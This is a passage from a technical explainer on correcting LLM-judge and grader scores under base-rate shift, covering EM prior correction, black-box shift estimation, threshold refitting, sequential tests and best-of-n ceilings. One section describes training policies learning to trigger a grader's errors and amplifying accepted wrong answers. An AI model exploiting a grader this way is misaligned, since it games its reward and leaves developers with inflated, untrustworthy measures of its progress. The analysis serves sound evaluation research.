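| 1 | 3 | 52 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 91 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 63 | 36 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 22 | 25 | 2.8 |

The model gave 54% of the essays a 2, but people gave that score to only 20%. Its overall average was still nearly right, at 1.89 against 1.97, because the essays were spread evenly across the grades and the errors at the two ends cancelled. They would not cancel in a class where most essays were strong or most were weak. If half of a strong class deserved 3 and half deserved 4, the model's average would be about 2.5 instead of 3.5. For a weak class split evenly between 0 and 1, it would be 1.2 instead of 0.5, so the 3-point gap between the two classes would shrink to 1.3.

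The top grade is the easiest to correct, because the model gave a 4 to 27% of the essays that people had given a 4 and to no others. If it gives a 4 to 10% of a new set, then an estimated 10 / 0.27, or about 37%, of the set deserve a 4. But each percentage point of sampling error in the 10% becomes nearly four points in the estimate.

The inversion is impossible if the distribution of the judge's scores for one grade is the same as for another, or is a mixture of the distributions for several others. It is unreliable if either is nearly true. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) discusses an error bound that includes the inverse of a matrix's smallest eigenvalue. With two grades, the smaller eigenvalue of M is J, so this is a general version of the 1/J problem.

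Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoids extreme scores on a six-point scale for reviewing papers, and estimated its confusion matrix from 200 labelled papers. Out of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The raw estimate was 312 and the corrected one 265. For "weak reject", the true number was 300, the raw estimate 322 and the corrected one 280, so the correction barely reduced the error. The corrected figures also varied roughly four times as much between simulations in these middle categories. When some grades are rare, they suggest merging them or assuming that the judge is rarely wrong by more than about one grade.

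Real judges also give extreme grades too rarely. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested an open-weight model on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test. The model put 60.1% of the essays in the middle of three bands, compared with 54.3% for the official scores. It rated 42.3% of the low-band essays too highly.

A realistic distribution of grades doesn't prove that a judge can tell good work from bad. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI markers gave physics essays an average of 52.4, against 66.3 from human markers. Showing the AI markers five example essays from across the range of human marks raised their average to 64.0. The paper warns that a model can move closer to the human average by learning what marks to expect without learning to recognise quality, especially since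 the human markers agreed poorly with each other. In that case M would be nearly impossible to invert, even if the average marks matched.

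## How can scores be corrected for a new base rate?

To accept or reject individual answers at a new base rate, a developer has to correct each answer's score, because a corrected pass rate only gives the share of answers that are good. The correction takes one line of arithmetic if the developer knows the new base rate. If not, they can first estimate the rate from the grader's outputs on the new answers.

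### When the developer knows the new base rate

Under pure label shift, the correction adds logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate) to every score's logit. It requires only the two base rates, but it assumes that the scores were calibrated at the old one.

The new base rate is usually estimated from a small labelled sample, so it is uncertain. With 200 labelled answers, an estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the grader was trained on balanced labels, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 50% at a base rate of 10%, but 36% at 6% and 59% at 14%. Extreme scores change less across this range. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 86% at a base rate of 6% and 94% at 14%.

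### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

The obvious guess at an unknown base rate is the grader's average score on the new answers. This average moves in the right direction but not far enough, because every score still contains the old base rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed an iterative procedure that removes it. The procedure is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, is missing. It has four steps:

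1. Take the old base rate as the first estimate of the new one.
2. Correct every raw score from the old base rate to the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a grader trained at a base rate of 50% gives five new answers the scores in the left-hand column.

| Raw score | Iteration 1 (estimate 50%) | Iteration 2 (estimate 38%) | At convergence (estimate 22%) |
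|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | **38%** | **31%** | **22%** |

The estimate starts at the old base rate of 50%, so the first iteration doesn't change the scores. Their average, 38%, becomes the new estimate. This corresponds to odds of 0.61 to 1, compared with the old odds of 1 to 1, so the second iteration multiplies the odds of every raw score by 0.61. The new average is 31%. Further iterations lower the estimate to 22%, where it stops changing.

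Five answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the procedure works well on a large set if its assumptions hold. For example, the informative grader from the first section scores answers 0.9 or 0.1 and is calibrated at a base rate of 50%. In a set of 1,000 answers of which 100 are good, it gives 180 answers a 0.9. Its average score is 24%, but EM lowers the base-rate estimate further, to the true rate of 10%.

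EM works because it searches for the base rate that makes the observed scores most likely. If s is a raw score, π the old base rate and q the candidate for the new one, it maximises the product over all answers of:

q·s/π + (1 − q)·(1 − s)/(1 − π)

The method needs the old base rate and a set of unlabelled scores from the new answers. It assumes label shift and calibrated scores, and it also works with more than two categories. Latinne and colleagues used it on a logistic regression model that labelled maps from remote-sensing data, and the classification rate rose by 5.8% (*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities May Significantly Improve Classification Accuracy*, 2001).

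### Estimating the base rate from the confusion matrix

Black-box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, uses verdicts instead of scores. The developer measures a confusion matrix on labelled answers at the old base rate, then counts the grader's verdicts on the new, unlabelled answers. For our usual grader, which accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a balanced labelled set gives this matrix:

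| Share of all labelled answers | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45% | 15% |
| Rejected | 5% | 35% |

Suppose the grader accepts 36% of the new answers. Let w_good be the share of good answers in the new set divided by their share in the labelled set, and define w_bad in the same way. Label shift multiplies each column of the matrix by its own weight, so:

0.45 × w_good + 0.15 × w_bad = 0.36

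0.05 × w_good + 0.35 × w_bad = 0.64

The solution is w_good = 0.2 and w_bad = 1.8, so good answers have fallen from 50% to 10% of the set. The developer can correct each score by multiplying its odds by 0.2/1.8, or one ninth. With two categories, this method is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, but the same equations work for any number. Developers can also use the weights to retrain the grader.

The method assumes that the shift is pure label shift, that every category in the new set also occurs in the labelled set, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. The grader can still be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. If a judge accepts every answer, the confusion matrix built from its verdicts is not invertible. However, its average scores for good and bad answers may still differ, and a variant of the method uses those instead.

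Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of the weights by a constant times:

(‖w‖² × log n / n + k × log m / m) / σ²

Here n is the number of labelled answers, m the number of unlabelled ones, k the number of categories and σ the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. The first term grows with the size of the shift. Collecting more unlabelled answers shrinks only the second term, so it can't make up for having too few labelled answers. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the share of the rarest category in the labelled data.

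Under the same assumptions, the mix of verdicts changes if and only if the mix of labels does, so a developer can check whether the base rate has changed by comparing the grader's verdicts on the old and new answers with a standard two-sample test. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, this test detected shifts almost as well as one that used the true labels.

When labels are scarce or J is low, the estimated weights can be far from the true ones. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed a regularised variant in 2019 that shrinks the weights towards 1, the value for no shift. This reduces variance but biases the estimate towards the old base rate. In the example above, shrinking both weights halfway to 1 would give 0.6 and 1.4, and an estimated base rate of 30% instead of 10%.

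### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats the scores as probabilities, so it can give wrong results when they are not. Suppose three graders sort the same answers into the same two groups but give the groups different scores. The higher-scoring group contains 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, and the new base rate is 10%.

| Scores of the two groups | Calibration on balanced data | EM's estimate of the new base rate |
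|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Calibrated | 10% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | Overconfident | 17% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | Underconfident | 0% |

The underconfident scores imply that at least 30% of answers fall in the higher group whatever the base rate. Only 18% do, so EM's estimate drops to the minimum, 0%. Black-box shift estimation gives 10% in all three cases because it uses the measured frequencies. All three graders have an average score of 50% on balanced data, so comparing the average score with the base rate would not reveal the problem.

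*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) summarises two findings from 2020. Alexandari and colleagues found that EM is hard to beat once the classifier has been recalibrated with a separate bias for each class. Garg and colleagues analysed EM and black-box shift estimation in one framework, and attributed the advantage of maximum likelihood, which EM computes, to calibration.

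Alexandari and colleagues recalibrated with bias-corrected temperature scaling. Ordinary temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, which makes a model more or less confident overall. The bias-corrected version also adds a separate constant to each class's logit, because division can't remove a fixed lean towards one class. With two classes, the method is the same as Platt scaling on the logit. Recalibration needs labelled answers at the old base rate, and EM then needs only unlabelled answers from the new set.

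Miscalibration sometimes does less damage than in the table. Iqbal and colleagues simulated a fairly accurate classifier with 150 classes and distorted its probabilities before running EM. They measured the error as total variation distance, the share of examples that would have to change class to turn the estimated mix into the true one. Without correction, the distance was 0.355. EM reduced it to 0.069 with calibrated probabilities and to 0.093 with underconfident ones, the worst case here as in the table.

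### Typed decision models under simulated shift

Iqbal and colleagues also tested label-free correction on real models, mainly Jev, a commercial typed decision model released in September 2026. A typed decision model returns probabilities for a list of options that the user supplies, instead of writing text. The study also covered two open typed decision models, the language models they were built from, and two classifiers trained on each task. The models classified requests to digital assistants (two datasets), the sentiment of financial news, hate speech, and question types. A judge that chooses between "good" and "bad" works in the same way, though none of these tasks is grading.

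The researchers simulated label shift by drawing a random mix of classes, centred on the training mix, and resampling the test set to match it. This guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held, so the experiment is a best case for the correction. They specified 35 statistical tests in advance, and the tests of shift used 50 such mixes. They measured calibration by the ECE of the chosen option, which compares the model's confidence in its choice with how often the choice is right.

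A zero-shot model such as Jev has no training base rate for the task, so the researchers used its implicit prior on a development set with the original mix of classes. This requires no labels.

EM with the implicit prior reduced Jev's ECE under shift by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. Jev was worst calibrated on these two tasks before any shift, with ECEs of 9.5 and 27.9 points. On the other three datasets, the change was not statistically significant. The sentiment result depended somewhat on which mixes the researchers drew. Over 2,000 mixes, the average reduction was 1.7 points for sentiment and 2.0 for hate speech.

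Recalibration with labels helped much more. The next table shows Jev's ECE averaged over a separate set of 200 mixes.

| Correction | Labels needed | Financial sentiment | Hate speech | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.7 | 27.1 | 5.9 |
| EM with the implicit prior | None | 8.9 | 25.4 | 4.9 |
| Prior correction with the true new mix | None, but the mix must be known | 6.3 | 18.3 | 4.6 |
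| Temperature scaling | Development set | 5.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling, then EM | Development set | 3.8 | 7.1 | 3.7 |

The development sets for these three tasks held between about 500 and 1,900 labelled examples. Correcting for the exact new mix still left most of the error on hate speech, because the shift hadn't caused most of it. On average, moderate shift raised Jev's ECE by only 0.2 points on sentiment and lowered it by 1.0 point on hate speech, compared with resampling at the original mix. A developer with a badly calibrated judge therefore gains more from labelling some of the old data than from estimating the new base rate precisely.

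The study also shows that the "old base rate" should be the model's implicit prior rather than the true class shares in the development data. On the sentiment task, 59.5% of the development examples were neutral, but Jev's implicit prior for that class was only 41.0%. When EM started from the true shares, Jev's ECE under shift was 17.2 points, compared with 10.7 with no correction. Every other zero-shot model also did worse on sentiment and hate speech with this starting point than with no correction.

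To see why this happens, suppose a lenient judge's average probability is 70% on a set where half the answers are good, and 70% again on a new set with the same base rate. If the developer gives EM an old base rate of 50%, EM treats the extra 20 points as a change in the answers and pushes the scores even higher. If the developer gives it 70% instead, the scores stay the same. Iqbal and colleagues stress that this does not make the individual probabilities correct, so EM with an implicit prior is not guaranteed to find the true base rate, even with unlimited data.

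EM also cannot correct a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying the odds by a constant leaves them at zero. Jev reports probabilities rounded to two decimal places, and it gave the correct option a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset. The same problem applies to an LLM judge that states its confidence as 0% or 100%.

The researchers also tried content-free calibration, another label-free method, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021. It runs the model on inputs with no content, such as "N/A", and divides the model's later probabilities by the probabilities it gave for those inputs. On the sentiment task, this raised Jev's expected calibration error under label shift from 10.7 to 47.2 points, so Jev's output on content-free inputs was a poor estimate of its bias on real sentences.

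### Refitting the threshold

A developer who needs only verdicts can leave the scores alone and move the threshold. If the scores are calibrated and the shift is pure label shift, this can give the same verdicts as correcting the scores. If the developer has labelled answers from the new set, they can use them to choose the threshold directly, even if neither condition holds. The scores still have to rank answers well enough to be useful, and the labelled answers have to represent the new set.

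The effect of keeping an old threshold varies widely between shifts. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model that accepted about 80% of development examples. Across 200 moderate shifts, the average increase in the error rate among accepted examples was at most 2.3 points for any model and dataset. But a single shift raised it by up to 22 points for Jev and up to 35 points for one of the open models. Because a developer faces one particular shift, the small average offers little assurance that the old threshold will still work well.

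Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, give a more extreme example. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the internal activations of a video-language model to predict whether the video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer a question. They trained it on one collection of videos and applied it unchanged to OVO-Bench, a benchmark where only 13% of the video windows contained the evidence.

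The probe still ranked windows fairly well on the new videos, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on them. But its threshold classified 99.3% of the windows as ready, so its accuracy was only 13.8%. The best threshold would have given 86.8%.

The change in base rate can't be the whole explanation, because prior correction would have left most of the wrong verdicts in place. The researchers weighted the two classes equally in training, so moving to a base rate of 13% should divide the odds by about 6.7. That turns a score of 0.9 into 0.57, which still counts as ready, and 79% of the windows scored above 0.9.

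Ben-Ami and colleagues then refitted only the threshold, using eight labelled videos from the new set. Each video contains many windows, so they had more than eight labels. They compared choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's J with Platt scaling that holds the slope fixed and fits only the intercept.

| Accuracy on new videos | Base rate | Old threshold | Refitted by J | Refitted by intercept | Best threshold | Always "not ready" |
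|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13% | 13.8% | 69.6% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 20% | 67.4% | 65.2% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 19% | 47.2% | 59.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

The J threshold does worse because J gives good and bad examples equal weight, while accuracy at these base rates depends mostly on the "not ready" windows.

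The researchers ran twelve such evaluations. In the seven with base rates between 13% and 29%, the old threshold was on average 23 points less accurate than the best one, and refitting it on the eight videos closed 92.7% of that gap. In the other five, the base rate was still 50%, the old threshold was already within 0.8 points of the best, and refitting made accuracy worse. A developer should have some evidence that the base rate has moved before refitting on so little data.

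The 92.7% figure also overstates the benefit of refitting the threshold. Where the base rate had shifted, even the best threshold beat always answering "not ready" by at most 2.8 points, and on OVO-Bench it did slightly worse. When positives are rare and the ranking is mediocre, few windows are more likely than not to contain the evidence, so the most accurate rule rejects nearly every window. Refitting stopped the probe from accepting almost every window, but it added almost no useful verdicts. The ranking was still useful for choosing between windows, which doesn't require a threshold.

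### Testing a proposed correction as labels arrive

Sometimes a developer already has a correction in mind, perhaps from EM or from experience with a similar model, and gets labelled answers one at a time. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) provides a test of whether those labels support the correction. For each new answer, the test divides the probability that the corrected score gave to the observed label by the probability that the raw score gave to it, and it multiplies these ratios together as the labels arrive.

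Take the informative grader again, with a proposed correction from a base rate of 50% to 10%.

| Raw score | Corrected score | Ratio if the answer is good | Ratio if the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 | 0.50/0.10 = 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.012/0.10 = 0.12 | 0.988/0.90 = 1.10 |

If the raw scores are right, each ratio averages 1, so the product doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the product then has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The developer can therefore check after every label and stop as soon as the product passes 20, without inflating the rate of false alarms. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this. Two bad answers with raw scores of 0.9 would be enough to stop, since each contributes a ratio of 5 and 5 × 5 = 25. If the true base rate is 10%, the formula in Choi's paper implies that this test needs about 20 labels on average.

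The test requires the developer to set the correction before seeing the labels. The developer can estimate it from an earlier batch if the test doesn't reuse any of that batch. A wrong correction reduces the chance of detecting a real shift but doesn't increase false alarms.

Passing the test shows only that the corrected scores predict the labels better than the raw ones. In this example, the product would tend to grow at any true base rate below about 25%, so a correction to 10% could pass even if the true base rate were 20%.

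The guarantee also depends on the raw scores being calibrated at the old base rate. Choi's experiments didn't use graders. They used simulated regression problems, in which a model predicts a number and how uncertain it is. With a calibrated model, the false alarm rate over 200 observations was about 3%. The rate rose to 36% when the real variance was twice what the model predicted, and to 91% when it was four times as large. An overconfident grader would probably also cause false alarms, because surprising labels would keep appearing even if the base rate hadn't changed.

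A good correction chosen in advance helps most when there are few labels. Choi measured the models' error on new data as the average negative log of the probability they gave to the outcome. The error was 1.79 without a correction, 1.65 with a correction estimated from ten observations, and 1.59 with the true correction. With larger batches, the estimated correction was competitive.

Choi's follow-up, *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026), adds a lower boundary of 1/20. If the product falls below it, the labels are evidence for the raw scores over the correction. The paper also extends the test beyond label shift, for example to changes in how variable the outcomes are. It shows that one kind of change can produce evidence for a correction designed for another. A grader that had started to accept more convincing wrong answers could therefore pass a test for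 a lower base rate, even if the base rate had not changed.

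## When does correcting the base rate fail?

Every base-rate correction assumes pure label shift, in which good answers get the same mix of scores as before, and bad answers do too. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that people normally use the same judge and prompt for the labelled and new answers. But a grader's error rates also depend on which answers it receives, so they can change even when the judge and prompt stay the same.

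### A new mix of problems

Suppose a grader is more reliable on easy problems than on hard ones.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 80% | 20% |
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 60% |
| Incorrect answers accepted | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that an accepted answer is correct | 95% | 27% |

A developer measures the grader on a set where half the problems are easy, then uses it where only a tenth are.

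| | Half easy | One tenth easy |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 26% |
| True positive rate | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Youden's J | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The true positive rate falls because 80% of the correct answers in the original set come from easy problems, compared with 31% in the new set.

The corrected pass rate is still fairly accurate here. The Rogan-Gladen estimator with the old error rates gives 22%, and the true rate is 26%. The lower true positive rate pulls the estimate down and the higher false positive rate pushes it up, so the two errors partly cancel.

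Correcting individual scores can do more damage. Suppose the grader accounts for difficulty and gives accepted answers a score of 0.95 on easy problems and 0.27 on hard ones. The shift here is covariate shift, so these scores are still right in the new set, but correcting the prior from 50% to 26% would lower them to 0.87 and 0.12.

If the grader gives only verdicts, the developer can correct the pass rate separately for each level of difficulty. This makes the estimate less precise, because J is only 0.2 on the hard problems. Lee and colleagues suggest a more general version, in which the error rates may depend on other features, such as an answer's length or style, as long as those rates are stable once the features are known.

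### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without seeing the right answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Differences in the problems can't easily explain this, because the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. The pattern held for nearly all the verifiers, and also in maths tests with a larger model and two other prompts. Verifiers accepted correct answers only slightly more often when stronger models wrote them.

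The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the mistakes of weak and strong models. Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never state a final answer. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum of two random primes is always even. The verifier caught this error. Strong models more often make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. When another language model checked the wrong answers for obvious errors, it found fewer in those from stronger models.

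A change this large can make a corrected pass rate badly wrong. Suppose two models each get 60% of problems right, and a grader accepts 95% of correct answers from both. The second model writes more convincingly, so the grader accepts 83% of its wrong answers but only 32% of the first model's, in line with the rejection rates above. The reported pass rates are then 90% for the second model and 70% for the first. A developer who measured the grader's error rates on the first model would estimate the second model's true pass rate at 92% instead of 60%.

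Even when the grader is a fixed program, its false positive rate can depend on which model it grades. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared the original tests for a set of programming problems with a much more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and this false positive rate was 0.97.

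Reward models showed a milder version of the effect. Iyengar compared how 19 of them scored wrong maths answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. But when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger one. Both right and wrong answers from the larger model seem to have scored higher, without becoming harder to tell from each other. A new threshold can correct for that, but choosing it requires labelled answers from the new model. EM would wrongly attribute at least part of the rise in scores to a higher base rate.

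How many wrong answers a grader catches also depends on how they were produced, even when those who produced them are equally capable. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models on spotting fake citations. Two of the models caught 87% to 94% of the fakes that the researchers made by altering real citations, but only 72% to 73% of those that a language model invented. A developer who measures a grader on deliberately corrupted answers may therefore overestimate how many natural mistakes it will catch.

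### Graders reject more correct answers to hard problems

In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, problem difficulty mainly affected the true positive rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The rejection rate for wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty, except that two reasoning models, which think at length before giving a verdict, caught more errors on easier problems.

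Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. For example, GPT-4o rejected a correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections involved this kind of mistake.

This can make J negative. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts the half of wrong answers that match its own. J is then −0.5, so a higher reported pass rate means fewer answers are correct. Zhou and colleagues found J below zero on hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three or four options.

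Ignoring these differences can lead a developer to overestimate an improvement, as Iyengar's results show. Iyengar predicted how much accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, would improve if a majority vote of nine judge calls, rather than a single call, decided which of 64 answers to accept. The predicted improvement was 10.0 points based on the judges' average error rates across all questions, and 4.6 points when Iyengar kept each question's answers together with the judges' verdicts on them. The actual improvement was 4.8 points.

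### Training removes the mistakes that the grader catches

The grader determines how a policy's answers change during training. Answers that the grader rejects become less common, so a growing share of the remaining wrong answers are ones it accepts.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. In each round, the policy writes answers, the grader rejects some, and the policy learns to write the same mix as the answers that remain. The grader accepts 90% of good answers and an average of 30% of bad ones. It accepts 10% of careless wrong answers and 70% of convincing wrong ones.

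| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Careless wrong answers | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| Convincing wrong answers | 17% | 19% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 57% | 68% |
| Estimated share of good answers, using the old error rates | 50% | 86% | 94% |

The policy really does improve, but the corrected pass rate exaggerates its progress because the false positive rate has more than doubled.

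If a is the grader's chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, one round changes the false positive rate to:

new FPR = FPR + Var(a) / FPR

The rate stays the same only if the grader is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. A deterministic grader, which always gives a particular answer the same verdict, is the opposite extreme. After one round, it would accept every answer the policy writes, right or wrong, so J would be zero and the verdicts would contain no further information.

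Real policies also write new kinds of answers, and they can learn to trigger a grader's errors. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever a verifier accepts, including wrong answers. There is little direct evidence of how error rates change during training, but Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. For graders that compare answers with a reference, they describe such a change as a hypothesis, supported mainly by a study by Zhou and colleagues. That study compared separate models, not one policy over time, and its verifiers had no reference answers.

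### Reweighting the old labels

The obvious remedy, labeling fresh answers from the policy and retraining the grader, is slow and expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes reusing the old labels instead.

The problem can be treated as covariate shift, in which people's preferences between two given answers stay the same but the policy starts to write different answers. A reward model usually can't match human preferences everywhere, so it learns to be accurate on the answers in its training data and may be less accurate on the new ones. Collecting more of the same data wouldn't fix this.

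Their method retrains the reward model on the original pairs, but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. The weight of a pair of answers A and B is:

w = [π_now(A) × π_now(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)]

where π_now and π_old are the probabilities that the current policy and the original one give to each answer. The researchers then train the policy further against the new reward model. They also change the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, and repeat the cycle.

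The first test of the new method used a toy problem in which each action was a point in a square and the reward model was a tiny network. Standard training stalled, but three rounds of the new method brought the policy close to the optimum.

The main language-model experiments used a larger reward model instead of people to label the training pairs and to judge how often the trained policy's answers beat reference answers.

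| Task and policy | Win rate with standard training | Win rate after three rounds of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three training runs, and each other row comes from one. The method also worked with GPT-4.1 nano as both the source of labels and the judge, raising the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

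It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reweighting. In a separate comparison on summaries, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing only the KL penalty, with the original reward model, gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement.

The weights were also nearly equal. Raw weights vary enough to make training unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times as likely to write then counts only 1.4% more. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they can't separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining.

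Reweighting can emphasise convincing wrong answers already in the old data, but it can't train the reward model on mistakes that appear in none of the old pairs. The theory avoids this problem because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so an infinite dataset would contain them all.

### How to check the assumption

The most useful check is to label a fresh random sample of the answers the grader now receives, then calculate the true and false positive rates separately for easy and hard problems. If the developer doesn't know which problems are hard, they can have a small model answer each one several times and see how often its answers differ. Zhou and colleagues' findings about difficulty held when they estimated it this way, using eight answers per problem.

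The sample has to contain enough wrong answers. In the training example, a standard test with 50 wrong answers from before training and 50 from after one round would detect the rise from 30% to 57% about four times in five. After two rounds, only 17% of answers are wrong, so the developer would need to label about 290 random answers to find 50 wrong ones. Detecting a small change takes many more wrong answers, about 3,000 from each set for the rise from 0.36 to 0.39 in the first example.

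If the grader gives numerical scores, the developer should also plot separate histograms for good and bad answers in both the old set and the new one. Scaling all four histograms to the same total area makes their shapes comparable.

| Change from old to new | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The shapes match, but the share of good answers differs | Label shift | Prior correction |
| Good and bad answers both score higher, by similar amounts | The grader favours the new model's style | Refit the threshold or intercept on new labels |
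| Bad answers score more like good ones | More convincing mistakes | Retrain or replace the grader |
| The shapes differ overall but match within each level of difficulty | A new mix of problems | Treat each level separately |

The assumption of pure label shift can be partly checked without new labels. If it holds, the reported pass rate must lie between the old false positive rate and the old true positive rate, apart from sampling noise. For numerical scores, the histogram of all the new answers must be a weighted average of the old histograms for good and bad answers. If no weights fit, the assumption is false. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption is true, because the pass rate can also rise when bad answers become more convincing, just as it would with a higher base rate.

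Iyengar recommends remeasuring the error rates whenever the model that writes the answers changes. For reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

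## What happens when the grader selects or filters answers?

Many systems leave the policy unchanged and use the grader only to choose among the policy's answers. They submit the highest-scoring of several samples or keep every answer that passes. The share of chosen answers that are good depends on the base rate of good answers, even if developers never read the scores as probabilities.

### Why more samples stop helping

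Suppose a pass/fail grader checks n answers to one question, and the system submits a random one of those that pass. If none pass, it submits any of them. As n grows, it becomes almost certain that at least one answer passes. The system then submits a random accepted answer, so its chance of being right is the grader's precision. Agrawal and colleagues derive this ceiling for a grader that never rejects a good answer:

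success rate with many samples = π / (π + (1 − π) × FPR)

With a false positive rate of 30%, the ceiling is 77% on a question the policy gets right half the time, and 27% on one it gets right a tenth of the time. Our usual grader also rejects 10% of good answers, which lowers these figures to 75% and 25%. On the harder question, it reaches its ceiling quickly:

| Samples | Chance that at least one is good | Chance that the submitted answer is good |
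|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 21% |
| 16 | 81% | 25% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 25% |

If a grader never accepts a bad answer, its false rejections only increase the number of samples needed. At a base rate of 10%, it takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance that at least one passes if the grader accepts every good answer, and 59 if it rejects half of them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false rejections slow best-of-n down but don't limit the accuracy it can reach. This doesn't hold if the grader also accepts some bad answers, because rejecting good ones then leaves a larger share of bad ones among those that pass. At a base rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 30%, rejecting half of the good answers lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 77% to 62.5%. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, because passing the grader multiplies the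 odds that an answer is good by that ratio.

Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if it raises the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Iyengar compared one judge call with a majority vote of nine on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers instead of 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones instead of 50.7%, so the ratio fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges in the pool. The extra calls changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points.

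False rejections do the most harm when there are few candidate answers. Iyengar also studied an agent that fixes software bugs, with a language model estimating the chance that each patch was correct. When the agent made one attempt per bug, rejecting patches rated below 50% reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second patch to use instead. Iyengar's planning method, which picks settings using a small labelled sample, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

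### Hard questions have lower ceilings

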